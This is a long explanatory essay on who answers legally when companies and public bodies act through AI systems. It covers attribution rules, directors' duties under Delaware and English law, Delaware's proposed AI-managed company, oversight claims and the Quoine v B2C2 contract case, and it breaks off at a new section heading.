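# How companies and public bodies act through AI systems, and who answers for the decisions

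## What it means for an organisation to own a decision

A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Every human being is a legal person. Companies, charities, universities and many public bodies are too, and lawyers call them juridical persons to distinguish them from humans. No legal system grants legal personhood to AI systems. Saudi Arabia announced "citizenship" for a humanoid robot called Sophia in 2017, but the Singapore law professor Simon Chesterman, in *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), describes this as a publicity stunt.

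Organisations use AI systems to make decisions about loans, job applicants, investments and welfare payments. Some now run AI agents, which take actions towards a goal, such as placing orders or sending letters, without a person approving each step. The law firm Freshfields reports in *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) that British financial policymakers are increasingly asking how existing rules will operate as firms move towards such systems.

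An organisation owns a decision when the decision binds it and it has to answer for the consequences. The law has long had rules that tie organisations to what people do in their name. Whether those rules still work when no person made the decision depends on which rule the case involves.

### How a company acts

Juridical persons do not all have the same powers. The Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, describes legal personality in *AI and the Law* (2025) as a bundle of rights and obligations that can differ from one kind of person to another. Temples in India and a river in New Zealand have versions of it. Theorists have never agreed on what a company is. On one view it is shorthand for a web of private agreements among its members, on another it is something the state creates, and on a third it has interests and an identity of its own. Chesterman recalls that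 the philosopher John Dewey remarked a century ago that courts manage without agreeing on which view is right.

Courts need rules of attribution, which determine when an act or a state of mind counts as the organisation's own. A company has no body, so it can act only through somebody else. In *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v The Securities Commission* (1995), a New Zealand appeal to the Privy Council in London, Lord Hoffmann wrote that there is no company "as such", "only the applicable rules". A company has done something only if somebody did it whose act counts as the company's under those rules.

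The law has three classic ways of linking a company to what people do. First, under the company's constitution and company law, a board resolution or shareholder vote is the company's own decision. Second, because boards cannot sign every lease and purchase order, the company appoints agents, who agree to act on its behalf and under its control, and whose acts within their authority bind it. Third, vicarious liability makes an employer liable for wrongs that its employees or agents commit in the course of their work. If a delivery driver wrongfully knocks down a cyclist while working, the wrong is the driver's, but the employer has to pay for it even though it never authorised it.

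*Meridian* shows that a company can be treated as knowing something its board does not know. The chief investment officer and a senior portfolio manager of an investment management company used funds it managed to buy a large block of shares in a listed company. According to vLex's headnote to *Meridian* (1995), they had the company's authority, but its board and managing director did not know about the purchase. The law required a buyer of that size to give notice as soon as it knew what it held, and the company gave none. The Privy Council held the company liable. It treated the investment officer's knowledge as the company's, because the disclosure rule would otherwise have had little effect. Until then, English lawyers had tended to look for a company's "directing mind and will", a phrase from a case decided eighty years earlier. According to a lecture published by Lincoln's Inn (2018),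 Lord Hoffmann's judgment in *Meridian* ended the dominance of that test. His approach was broader, but the knowledge attributed to the company still came from a person who knew about the shares.

### Why the law treats software as a tool

Software fits none of the three links. Votes at a board meeting come from directors. A legal agent has to be a person who can consent to the role and owe duties to the principal. Vicarious liability does not extend to software either, as the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, explained in July 2026. According to the summary in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), one party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and an AI system is neither a person nor liable for anything.

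So the law attributes what software does to whoever uses it. Chesterman compares an algorithm's error to a slip of the pen, which still binds the writer. American statutes on electronic transactions already recognise contracts made by programs, without treating the programs as legal persons. Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting of the taskforce's statement, told the Law Gazette that in practice there is always a user, "someone who has decided to deploy AI for the purpose".

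This is a sensible starting point, and it resolves most of the question when the dispute is about whose act something was. But it has an odd effect on claims for carelessness. Suppose a warehouse employee drives a forklift into a visitor. If the driver was careless, the employer pays, however well it chose and trained him. If the forklift is autonomous, there is no driver to have been careless, so a visitor who sues the warehouse in negligence has to show that some person was careless in choosing, testing or running the machine. An injured employee may have a stronger claim than the visitor, because employers owe their staff a "non-delegable" duty to provide a safe system of work. Hospitals owe a comparable duty to treat patients safely. Mishcon de Reya report the taskforce's view that whoever owes such a duty is likely to be liable for harm that an AI system causes in breach of it, even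 if allowing the system's use was not negligent. The taskforce's statement does not bind the courts, though judges will probably find it persuasive.

### Organisations as agents in their own right

Describing software as a tool works well when one person uses one program. It works less well for an investment office whose software reads the news, makes the forecast, picks the trade and sends the order, because it is then hard to say where the user's thinking ends and the tool begins. Philosophers of group agency have a more useful description.

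In 1979 the American philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation can be a moral person, and he located its agency in its "internal decision structure". This consists of a chart of posts and levels of authority, and rules for recognising when what passes through those posts counts as the corporation's decision and not merely that of the people in it. Individuals contribute reports, votes and signatures, which the structure turns into something the corporation does for its own reasons.

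Christian List and Philip Pettit later gave the idea a more exact form. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) defines an intentional agent as something that represents how things are, has preferences about how it would like them to be, and can act on the basis of both. A well-organised firm meets all three conditions. List adds that economists and political scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, which gives a provisional reason to think they really are agents.

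A group's view can differ from the sum of its members' views. Suppose a small committee's policy is to sell a holding if and only if the shares are overvalued and the client needs cash.

| | Overvalued? | Client needs cash? | Sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition for selling and a majority rejects the sale. The committee can follow its own policy by letting the votes on the two conditions decide, but then it sells although two of its three members think it should not. That decision comes from the committee's procedure as much as from any of its members. List and Pettit proved general results showing that, under fairly mild assumptions, a group cannot guarantee consistent views if its view on each point depends only on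 what its members think about that point.

Nothing in the procedure requires member B to be human. Replacing B, or all three members, with models that gave the same answers would not change the outcome. List even calls group agents a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on social instead of electronic hardware. If that is right, a company can replace people with software post by post and go on acting as one agent, with the same name, assets and contracts, without outsiders noticing. In *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History*, the company lawyer Susan Watson reaches a similar conclusion from legal history. In 1657 the board of the English East India Company was already answerable to a permanent fund of capital and not to its shareholders' instructions, and human boards have worked under tight constraints ever since. Watson calls replacing them with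 AI "an incremental change".

List points out that human beings make up a group agent, but usually only create and run an AI system. He accepts that individuals can be responsible for what either kind of agent does if they carried out the act knowingly and willingly, authorised it as a director, owner or regulator might, or designed the system that produced it. When software takes over a post, no person carries out the act any more. Individual responsibility then rests with the people who approved or built the system, often long before the event and with no particular decision in mind.

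Those remaining shares of responsibility may not add up to much. List illustrates the shortfall with a case that did not involve AI, the 1987 sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which killed almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet nobody bore legal responsibility in proportion to the disaster. For such cases, he proposes holding the organisation itself responsible, in civil and even criminal law, a position he also defends in *Group Responsibility* (2019). For autonomous AI in high-stakes uses he would go further, and have regulators permit it only if engineers have built the system to act as a moral agent or someone has agreed in advance to take on its liability. A published reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, argues that requiring AI to be a moral agent is too onerous and doubts that liability agreements can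 fill the gap on their own. That criticism does not undermine the case for holding the organisation responsible, which is the part of List's proposal that matters most for a company that has replaced its staff with software.

### Why none of this needs AI personhood

The company in these examples is already a legal person. It can own the portfolio, employ the traders and defend the lawsuit whether its forecasts come from an analyst or a model. Proposals to make AI systems legal persons too, such as the European Parliament's 2017 suggestion of a status for "electronic persons", are meant to address harm for which nobody seems liable, which is a different problem.

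Chesterman thinks they would make that problem worse. He argues that most legal systems could grant AI systems legal personality, but that none has to and none should for now. If a self-driving car were its own legal person, the manufacturer could tell a victim to sue the car, which owns nothing. Developers would be shielded much as limited liability shields shareholders. He prefers traceable code, strict duties of oversight and compulsory financial security. He also finds no moral ground for personhood, since no AI system has given evidence of consciousness.

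Chesterman rejects the analogy between AI systems and companies partly because corporate decisions can ultimately be traced to human beings. This is the weakest step in his argument, because it holds only while people fill the company's posts. A company can leave those posts empty without losing its legal status, and in the extreme case software controls the company. An ordinary company can therefore create the problem he hopes to keep out of the law, a legal person whose decisions cannot be traced to humans. This does not strengthen the case for AI personhood, since an AI with legal personality but no assets still could not compensate anyone.

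### Four questions to ask of any decision

"Who is responsible?" runs together several things that the law keeps apart. Four questions separate them:

1. Is the output the organisation's own act?
2. Can the required fault be found anywhere?
3. Is there an identifiable human who had the power and the information to decide otherwise?
4. Can an outsider find out what happened and get redress from someone able to pay?

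Attribution settles whether the act was the organisation's. The fault required, if any, depends on the claim. Some contract terms can be breached without fault, negligence requires a failure to take reasonable care, and many offences require intent or knowledge. The absence of fault does not always mean the law is defective, since, as the Law Commission observes, plenty of harm that humans cause leads to no liability either.

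The question about an identifiable human guards against nominal accountability, where an organisation names someone as responsible who lacked the power, information or time to decide otherwise. By naming that person, the organisation can complete a form, and even satisfy a regulator, when no one made the decision.

Getting redress takes both money and evidence. The Law Commission warns that victims may need costly experts to show why a system did what it did, and that trade secrets may keep the data from them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) adds that the technical standards AI agents use to identify themselves can show that an agent had permission to enter a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or under what authority it acted. Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own registry as the solution, but the standards have this gap whether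 or not the registry is a good one.

Suppose a fund company manages a client's shares at its own discretion. At two in the morning, its AI agent misreads a news report and sells everything the client holds. Prices recover by morning, but the client has lost a lot of money. The company's file lists a portfolio manager as responsible for the account. She looks after four hundred accounts, was asleep at the time, and received no alert.

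The sale was the company's act. The orders went out through its trading account, under a power the client had given it, and it cannot tell the buyers that nobody sold. Whether the company was at fault is much less certain. If the sale exceeded a daily limit in the contract, that breach may be enough by itself to establish fault. Without a limit in the contract, the client has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and the company may answer that it tested the agent for a year and saw no such error. The portfolio manager could not have stopped the sale, so she is accountable for it in name only. Whoever approved overnight trading without a limit did have a choice, but it was about a general policy and not this client. The company can probably pay compensation because it is likely to be solvent and insured, but the records that would explain the sale are held by the company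 and perhaps by the model's supplier, not by the client.

If a human trader on the night desk had misread the same report, the sale would still be the company's act, and the client would still have the same company to claim against. But if she was careless, the client would not need to prove any other fault, because the company is vicariously liable for hers. She could have decided otherwise, and the client's lawyer could call her as a witness and ask why she didn't.

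## What directors may leave to software, and what they still answer for

The choice that mattered in the overnight sale was to let the agent trade without a limit. Authority for such choices comes from the board, either directly or through the managers it appoints. Company law has detailed rules on how much of its work a board may delegate, but the people who wrote them assumed it would delegate to humans.

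### What a Delaware board can hand over

Delaware law governs a large share of American business. Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that the state has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue.

Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires a corporation's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board. The words "under the direction of" let directors delegate, so they don't have to approve every purchase order. They can hire a chief executive, who hires staff, who use whatever tools suit the work. A corporation's founding certificate can also move the board's powers elsewhere, but only to a "person or persons", which seems to rule out giving them to an AI model.

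Delaware's section 141(b) requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. A company is a legal person but cannot be a director, so software would remain ineligible even if the law made it a legal person too. Section 141(c) lets a board give most of its powers to a committee, but only directors can sit on it. The full board must keep some powers, such as recommending a merger to the shareholders.

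A board can come close to abdicating its duties without formally delegating anything. Suppose a bank's directors resolve that it will make every loan its model recommends. On paper, they have only adopted a lending policy, but Delaware courts also consider whether directors can still do their job. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a shareholder objected to a contract that entitled the chief executive to a large payment if he decided in good faith that the board was unreasonably interfering with his management. The Delaware Supreme Court accepted that a contract could amount to abdication if it prevented directors from doing their duty, but held that this one did not. A business decision may limit a board's future freedom without being an abdication.

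By that standard, a lending policy that the directors can cancel at their next meeting is probably safe. It becomes less safe as the bank dismisses its loan officers and loses the ability to lend without the model. The board can still legally cancel the policy, but doing so might mean closing the business.

### Relying on a model's advice

More often, a model gives advice and the directors decide. Section 141(e) makes directors "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information and opinions from its officers, employees and board committees. Directors are also protected when they rely in good faith on outside advisers, if they reasonably believe the matter is within the adviser's expertise and the company chose the adviser with reasonable care. But the adviser has to be a person. An analysis on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' briefings, concludes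 that a board must therefore rely on the people who use and validate the AI rather than on the AI's output.

A lawyer defending directors could argue that a forecast stored on the company's systems is one of its records. Courts are unlikely to welcome this argument, because it would give an unchecked forecast more protection than a written opinion from an investment bank, which the company must at least choose with care.

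Suppose a bank's board is deciding whether to buy a portfolio of mortgages that a model values at $400 million. The finance chief has tested the model against past sales, found that it overvalues rural property, and told the board. The directors are relying on her, and section 141(e) applies as usual. If she had forwarded the figure unchecked, the board paper would not contain her opinion, even with her name on it. *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains that directors must believe the advice lies within the expert's professional competence. A finance chief can know mortgages well without knowing why the model priced these as it did, and her competence covers only what she can vouch for. A 2026 article on the same blog states the limit as a rule against "blind reliance".

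Directors who lose this protection are not automatically liable. A shareholder who accuses them of carelessness still has to prove gross negligence, and most large Delaware corporations have adopted a charter clause that spares directors from paying damages for it. Even with the protection, directors can be liable on other grounds. Uebler (2020) argues that section 141(e) should help every director who reasonably relied on an expert, but notes that the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, has confined it to directors with no personal interest in the deal who face a claim for lack of care. So whether a model counts as an expert will seldom determine whether an honest director of a large company pays damages, and has more effect on what the board demands to see before it votes.

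### Where delegation becomes abdication

English law reaches a similar result through general duties. The Companies Act 2006 requires a company to have at least one human director. Section 173 requires each director to exercise independent judgment. A director may take advice from a model, as she may from a banker, but she must make the decision herself. Section 174 requires reasonable care, skill and diligence. A director must show the competence expected of anyone in her post and use any greater knowledge she has, so a former machine-learning engineer on a bank's board cannot defend herself by saying that her colleagues don't understand models.

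The standard articles that many British companies adopt let directors delegate their powers to a "person or committee". Software is neither, so directors who use it to do their work remain responsible for that work.

The best guide to how closely directors must supervise software is a case about a human trader, *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999). Barings, a London bank, collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson lost more than £800 million through unauthorised trades in Singapore while reporting large profits. The High Court disqualified three former directors of companies in the group. The judge held that directors may trust competent subordinates but must understand the business well enough to supervise them, and that how much supervision is enough depends on the facts. Leeson's reported profits were far too high for the low-risk trading he was supposed to be doing, and his superiors accepted them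 without finding out how he made them. A board that accepts unexplained profits from a trading model makes the same mistake, and it cannot claim that the model lied to it.

Montagnani and Passador (2026) propose a different test for applying the business judgment rule, under which courts normally presume that directors acted in good faith and on adequate information. They think courts should extend that deference only where AI mediates human judgment, not where it replaces it, because otherwise the rule would protect directors who abdicated their responsibility. This is too strict as a general test. A supermarket chain that lets software order its milk has replaced human judgment, and no one would accuse its board of neglecting its duties. The *Barings* test of supervision works for both milk orders and a trading desk, since it requires more supervision where an error would do more damage.

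Supervision can also fail because directors are too afraid to disagree with the AI. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, predicts that directors will benchmark their decisions against the prediction of the company's AI. If a decision loses money, directors who overruled the AI will have its forecast on record for any claimant to find, while those who followed it can cite the forecast in their defence. Cautious directors therefore have a reason to follow the model even against their own judgment, which section 173 forbids.

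### Software with a place at the table

A few organisations have announced that AI systems joined their boards. In 2014, Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, announced this of VITAL, an algorithm that assessed companies working on age-related disease. Hong Kong law did not recognise VITAL as a director, and the firm treated it as an observer. Its human directors nevertheless agreed not to back any company that VITAL had not endorsed. This gave the software a veto, which most directors don't have, but the human directors could choose to stop honouring it.

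In 2024 IHC, a conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, gave its system, Aiden Insight, a more limited role. It attends board meetings as an observer, analyses data and offers advice, but has no vote.

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, went furthest when it announced in October 2025 that a system called SKAI would sit on its board with a vote. Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies reserves board seats for natural persons, so unless the separate legislation on the fund provides otherwise, SKAI's vote has no legal force of its own. If the human directors split evenly and SKAI's vote decided the result, anyone who disliked the decision could challenge it. In all three cases, a court could hold only the humans on the board to a director's duties.

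### Delaware's proposed artificial intelligence company

Delaware has considered going beyond observers. In July 2025 Governor Matt Meyer signed House Joint Resolution 7, which directed the state's AI Commission to work with the secretary of state on a regulatory sandbox for agentic AI in corporate governance. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which participants are exempt from some rules. The resolution did not change company law, and the state's announcement, Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025), acknowledged that a sandbox would require legislation.

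Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, told the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission "we have way more questions than any kind of answer", according to Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*. She thought an AI agent might raise money or buy companies, but probably could not form a limited liability company (LLC), a business form whose owners set most of its internal rules by private agreement. The resolution's deadline for a report was 2 January 2026, according to BillTrack50. In late December, the commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) described a subcommittee still refining ideas into potential draft legislation.

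A full draft appeared in June 2026, but Quinn reports that no one had introduced it in the General Assembly, the state legislature, as of 19 November. Sixteen months after the resolution, there was therefore still no sandbox. Spotlight Delaware (2026), a local news organisation, expects the draft to be introduced in 2027.

The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create a new kind of legal person, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). An AIC would have no board. Its single owner, called the member, would designate an AI agent as manager, and the agent would run the business without routine human supervision. Ordinary corporations would still need human directors, but a corporation could own an AIC and move part of its business into it.

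The draft addresses two of the gaps in attribution. Software cannot normally be a legal agent, so the draft counts the AI manager as a "person" for this purpose and makes it an agent of the AIC. Rules about knowledge usually require a human who knew, so the draft presumes that the AIC knows any fact its AI agent possesses or can derive from its training. It also presumes that the agent intended whatever consequences an ordinarily prudent individual would have foreseen. The presumption of knowledge is very broad, because a general-purpose model can derive many facts from its training, including ones that have never come up in the company's business.

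The member is much better protected. It must keep the AIC "adequately capitalized", which means solvent and holding at least a minimum amount of cash and assets that the secretary of state would set. Creditors can enforce that obligation. If the AIC had enough capital at the time, the member is not liable merely because the AIC was its instrument. This protection does not apply if the member used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or let it do business that the member knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. "Wilful" here also includes violations that the person should have recognised.

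Someone injured by an AIC would want to know whether anybody had supervised it. The member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, but until a court appoints a receiver, only the member can sue in the AIC's name to enforce them. The draft requires members to keep records for only two years after the trial ends, but some claims can be brought up to three years after a dissolved AIC publishes notice. A claimant might therefore sue in time and find that the logs no longer existed. Participants' submissions to the state would not be public, and no one could appeal the sandbox committee's decisions to a court.

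Other safeguards are better. During the trial, an AIC could deal only with other organisations, not with individual consumers, and would have to tell each organisation in advance how to complain and that the state does not endorse the AIC. Criminal and consumer protection law would still apply. But disclosure to customers does not help a passer-by knocked down by the AIC's delivery robot. Watson describes a proposal by the law professors John Armour and Horst Eidenmueller to make liability insurance compulsory for companies run by algorithms. The Delaware draft permits insurance but does not require it, so the passer-by depends on the AIC's minimum capital, for which the draft gives no figure.

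Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that autonomous businesses will exist whatever legislators do, and that an AIC would at least give people a defined entity to sue. Without it, they say, the activity will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure. Both have an interest in the result. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework. Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee that admits applicants and sets the minimum capital, and she told the commission that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", according to Spotlight Delaware. Company taxes and fees already supply about a third of those revenues.

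Their argument is also weaker than it seems, because when an AI agent runs a business through an ordinary Delaware LLC, people can already sue the LLC. The AIC adds clearer rules on whose acts and knowledge count, a capital requirement, and protection for the owner. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the draft's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to take part would be testing an autonomous company with a liability shield. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that the Berkeley law professor Andrew Baker found the shield too generous. In October 2026 James Comer, the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer asking for documents on the plan and warned that his inquiry could lead to federal legislation.

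### Rhee's case for AI managers

In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, the law professor Robert Rhee (2025) would allow sufficiently advanced AI systems to manage LLCs, but not corporations. Corporations must have human managers, whereas any legal person, including another company, may manage an LLC or partnership. If the law made such an AI system a legal person, it could manage an LLC under existing rules. Rhee thinks this could create more value than using AI only as a tool. He would keep AI out of the management of corporations because they have always been more consequential and their failures could do more harm to society.

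He bases the limit on a firm's legal form, which is a poor measure of how much damage the firm can do. Bloomberg, the financial data company, is a limited partnership, and the American arm of the carmaker Stellantis is an LLC, while many corporations consist of one shop. A limit based on size or type of activity would serve his purpose better. An AI manager with no assets also could not pay damages for breaching its duties, which was Chesterman's objection to AI personhood in general.

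Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, calls an AI manager a nonstarter unless it can fulfil a manager's legal duties. He would have owners write those duties into a contract, approve certain decisions themselves, monitor the system and keep the power to remove it. Owners have a reason to monitor it because they may be liable to third parties. This is sensible, but it shifts nearly all the work of accountability from the AI to the owners. The Delaware draft differs here, since a member who has supplied enough capital can largely stop worrying about liability. Rhee's version is safer, and it could work without making the AI a legal person. But some lawyers believe LLC law already allows software to control a company with no human owner, which would leave nobody to monitor it.

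### When directors answer personally

If a board neglects its AI systems and the company is harmed as a result, shareholders may sue the directors for damages, claiming they breached their duty of oversight. This duty requires directors and officers to set up a system for reporting serious legal risks to them and to act on those reports. It comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), in which shareholders sued the directors of a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen, who approved a settlement in the case, described this type of claim as possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

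*Stone v. Ritter* (2006) settled that shareholders suing directors for failed oversight must prove that the directors either utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or had one and consciously ignored it. Both require bad faith, so directors who tried and did badly are not liable. Claimants bring this claim despite its difficulty because charter clauses that excuse carelessness do not excuse bad faith.

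For years courts dismissed nearly all of these cases early, but in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had received alarming test results, but the board had no committee on food safety and no procedure for receiving reports on it. The court reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and that the directors had made no effort to monitor it at board level.

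In January 2023 the Court of Chancery extended directors' duty of oversight to officers, though usually only for the area they run. McDonald's shareholders had sued the company's former head of human resources, alleging that he ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. A few weeks later, the court dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors, who had taken steps to respond. The ruling on officers could matter more for AI than any ruling on directors, because the chief technology officer is more likely than the board to have seen the warnings.

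No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by May 2026, according to the lawyers Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (2026). The nearest comparison may be cybersecurity. Hackers used a SolarWinds product to break into its customers' systems, and shareholders sued, complaining that the board had gone more than two years without a report on cybersecurity. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2022. It thought the board's oversight was poor but found no bad faith, and the directors had not allowed the company to break the law.

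A claim about AI would therefore be strongest where using the software broke a law central to the business. Suppose a mortgage lender's model unlawfully rejects applicants because of their race. If the board had no means of learning about discrimination, the claim would resemble *Marchand*. If internal auditors had warned the directors twice and the minutes showed no discussion, it would be stronger still. If the board had received quarterly fairness reports that happened to be wrong, the claim would almost certainly fail. And if a lawful forecasting model lost the lender a fortune, shareholders would have no oversight claim, because that would be a business loss.

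Boards also use AI to do the monitoring. According to the 2026 article on CLS Blue Sky Blog, directors need not understand how such a system works internally or ensure that it is flawless, but they must make a good-faith effort to validate and supervise it. Bongiorno and colleagues add that opaque systems make it harder to work out what caused an incident. Together, these points give directors an awkward incentive to choose a weak monitoring system, because a sensitive one generates warnings they can later be accused of ignoring, while one that misses everything leaves no warnings. Directors who knew the system was a sham could still be liable, but a shareholder would have to prove that they knew.

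### Naming someone in advance

Delaware law identifies a responsible person after the damage, while British financial regulation requires firms to name one beforehand. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, a firm must give regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise her without proving bad faith. It must prove that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have been expected to take.

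The regulators have used the regime against a manager whose technology failed. TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018 and left many of them unable to reach their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' safety, fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620. A supplier had done much of the work, and the regulator found that he had not done enough to check whether the supplier was ready. An executive who accepts an AI supplier's assurances without testing them could expect similar treatment.

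There is no separate senior manager role for AI. But the Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks that use their own models to calculate capital to make a senior manager responsible for managing model risk. Firms that trade by algorithm must also certify that the staff who approve the algorithms are fit for the job. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, said in September 2025 that it did not plan new rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including this regime. In January 2026 it opened a review of AI's longer-term effects on retail finance. The same month, Parliament's Treasury Committee called the FCA's approach too passive and asked for guidance by the end of the year on how far senior managers must understand the AI they answer for.

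The committee was right that naming someone in advance can produce nominal accountability as easily as real accountability. The portfolio manager who slept through the overnight sale was also named in a file. The regime improves on that arrangement because the person named must be senior enough to refuse the system or pay for better controls, and she is judged on how she used that power. It works less well if "reasonable steps" comes to mean obtaining a human sign-off on each output, because reviewers can miss errors they are supposed to catch. If she took every reasonable step and the model still failed in a way no one expected, the regime does not find her at fault, and it shouldn't.

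### Who gets the money

None of these duties is owed to the people an AI system harms. The oversight duty is owed to the company, so if shareholders win, the damages go to the company. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, shareholders used *Marchand* to sue the directors for failing to monitor aircraft safety. The case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing. The victims' families had to bring their own claims. Fines under the British regime don't go to the people harmed either. TSB's customers received £32.7 million in redress, but the bank paid it, not the executive whom the regulator fined.

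This objection is correct about relying on directors' duties for compensation. It is a weaker argument against having the duties, because a manager who might lose her career over a trading agent has a reason to set a limit on it before anyone is harmed. Enforcing the duties can also uncover facts that victims could not have discovered themselves. But insurance weakens the incentive for directors, and the need to prove bad faith weakens it further.

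Victims can sometimes sue a director personally if she committed the wrong herself or helped the company commit it, but this is harder when the company acts through software. In *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024), the UK Supreme Court held that directors who cause their company to infringe a trade mark are liable alongside it only if they knew the essential facts that made the act wrongful. A director who approved an AI trading agent a year ago knows nothing about the sale it made last night, so a client who lost money in that sale will usually have to claim against the company.

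## Contracts, statements and harm produced by a company's software

A client who sues over the overnight sale has to start with something the software did. Other claimants will start with a contract a program made, an answer a chatbot gave, or an injury. Many of these claims depend on what the company knew or how careful it was, but perhaps nobody there thought about the output.

### Thirteen trades on a faulty exchange

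The leading case on contracts between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. By its own estimate, it also did about 98% of the market-making there, using a program that placed buy and sell orders at prices taken from other exchanges. B2C2, an English company, traded there with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost single-handedly.

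On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders for Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that customers could buy with Bitcoin. By 19 April hardly any of the existing orders were left.

Two customers, the firm Pulsar and the trader Yu Tomita, had borrowed Ethereum from Quoine. The exchange's software constantly estimated the cost of buying it back, based on the orders then available. With so few sellers left, the estimate rose sharply, and the software treated both customers as unable to repay. It automatically closed their positions by buying Ethereum at the best price available, however high.

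The best price came from B2C2. Its software normally calculated a price from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen had foreseen that there might sometimes be too few orders, so he gave the program a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin per Ethereum to keep it running. The programs made 13 trades at or just below that price, roughly 250 times the market price of about 0.04 Bitcoin. B2C2 received about 3,092 Bitcoin for Ethereum worth about 12 Bitcoin.

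Early the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took the Bitcoin back. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, because Quoine's terms said that filled orders were irreversible. A risk warning on Quoine's website mentioned cancelling trades at an "aberrant value", but Quoine had not given users enough notice of it to make it part of the contract.

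### The programmer's knowledge

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. For example, if a shop misprints a price and the buyer realises it, the buyer cannot hold the shop to that price. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a term and the other side actually knows of the mistake. If the other side only ought to have known, a court may still set the contract aside, provided that side behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what somebody knew or ought to have known, and everyone at B2C2 learned of the trades after they had happened.

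The Court of Appeal rejected the defence by four votes to one. It readily found that contracts existed, although no human on either side knew that the programs were making them. An English court had reached the same result in 2007 for insurers whose software issued policies automatically, and the reasoning goes back to a case about a ticket machine in a car park. The majority also thought that the two customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work, which is a mistake about the circumstances and not about a term such as the price.

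In case that was wrong, the majority also considered what B2C2 knew. It concluded that the programmer's knowledge counts, from the time he writes the program until the contract forms. The period extends that far because someone might discover a mistake later and leave the program running to profit from it. The court then has to decide whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of that.

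The trial judge accepted that Boonen chose the fallback price mainly to keep the software working and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had first set it at a very high number, then cut it to 50 and later to 10. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely, and he did not learn of Quoine's breakdown until it was over. Quoine had therefore broken its contract by cancelling the trades. The court left the amount of damages for a later hearing and rejected B2C2's separate claim that Quoine had held the Bitcoin on trust.

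Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and traders who use them do not accept the risk of every absurd result. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought if told what was happening. In his view, that trader could only have concluded that something had gone badly wrong, and Boonen's email showed that Boonen thought so too as soon as he saw the trades. Lord Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades under the more flexible power to set contracts aside, so that a court could protect anyone who had innocently bought the Bitcoin in the meantime.

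The majority replied that this was artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a chance to review the results. That is a fair answer between professional traders, who could have agreed on a proper error clause. Reversing the trades was also more complicated than the dissent suggests, because B2C2's software had already resold nearly a third of the Bitcoin on nine other exchanges, although B2C2 did not rely on this. But the majority's test is extremely hard to meet, because a programmer almost always has some innocent reason for a fallback price, and one such reason is enough to defeat the claim.

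### When nobody chose the price

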